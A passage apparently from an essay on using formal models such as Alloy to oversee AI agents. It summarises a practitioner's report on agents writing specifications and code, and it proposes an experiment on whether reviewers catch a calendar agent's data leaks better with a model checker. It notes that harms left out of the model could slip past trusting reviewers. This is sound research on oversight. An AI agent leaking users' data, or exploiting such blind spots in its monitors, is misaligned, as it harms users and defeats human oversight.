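### A field report from software teams

*A field report of using Alloy with agent-based development*, a post on the Alloy discussion forum by a practitioner who leads teams building large distributed systems, describes a different division of work. Agents write the specifications, the Alloy models, the code and the tests, and software gathers the results into a file of evidence. People then review whether this evidence is enough to show that the system is dependable. The models describe the software the agents build, and do not restrict the agents while they work.

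The author writes that "review fatigue" is real and that the teams rely on organised evidence so people can focus on the critical parts. The teams measured no improvement in code generation from adding Alloy to the specifications, but found that it exposed defects in the specifications themselves. When a bug appears, an agent first examines the specification and model to check whether the design has a gap or the code is wrong. The author says that even junior engineers get good results and can learn Alloy's basics within a day.

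This is one person's favourable account of a system they helped create. The post gives no figures for defects missed or time saved, and the teams use so many other checks that Alloy's contribution is hard to isolate. Another forum member, less comfortable with the notation, wrote, "I struggle with reading models unless they are well explained." The teams also keep a separate design document with state diagrams, mostly for human readers. Their experience suggests that people can benefit from a model without reading much of it.

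### The comparison these studies lack

None of these studies compares how many bad actions are caught by overseers who have a formal model of an AI agent and by overseers who have only its plans or logs. The experiments on reading specifications are the closest, but they used games and short formulas, and every participant saw a specification. They give good reason to doubt that an overseer can approve a specification just by reading it. The case for asking a solver specific questions is stronger but indirect, because it relies on the fact that a solver can search every modelled action and people struggle to, rather than on evidence that reviewers make better decisions with the answers.

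A direct test could use recorded runs of the calendar agent, a few of them containing a leak. It should compare reviewers who have the specification, reviewers who don't, and a third group who see the log and can query a model checker. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as missed leaks, because a reviewer who rejects every run catches every leak. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points between two groups would take about 35 people in each if scores varied as much as in Hurley's experiment.

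Some of the bad runs should involve harms that the model leaves out, such as an email to a shared mailbox. The model checker would report no leak in these runs, and reviewers who saw that result might stop looking. If they missed more of these harms than the people who had only the log, the model would have made these harms harder to find.
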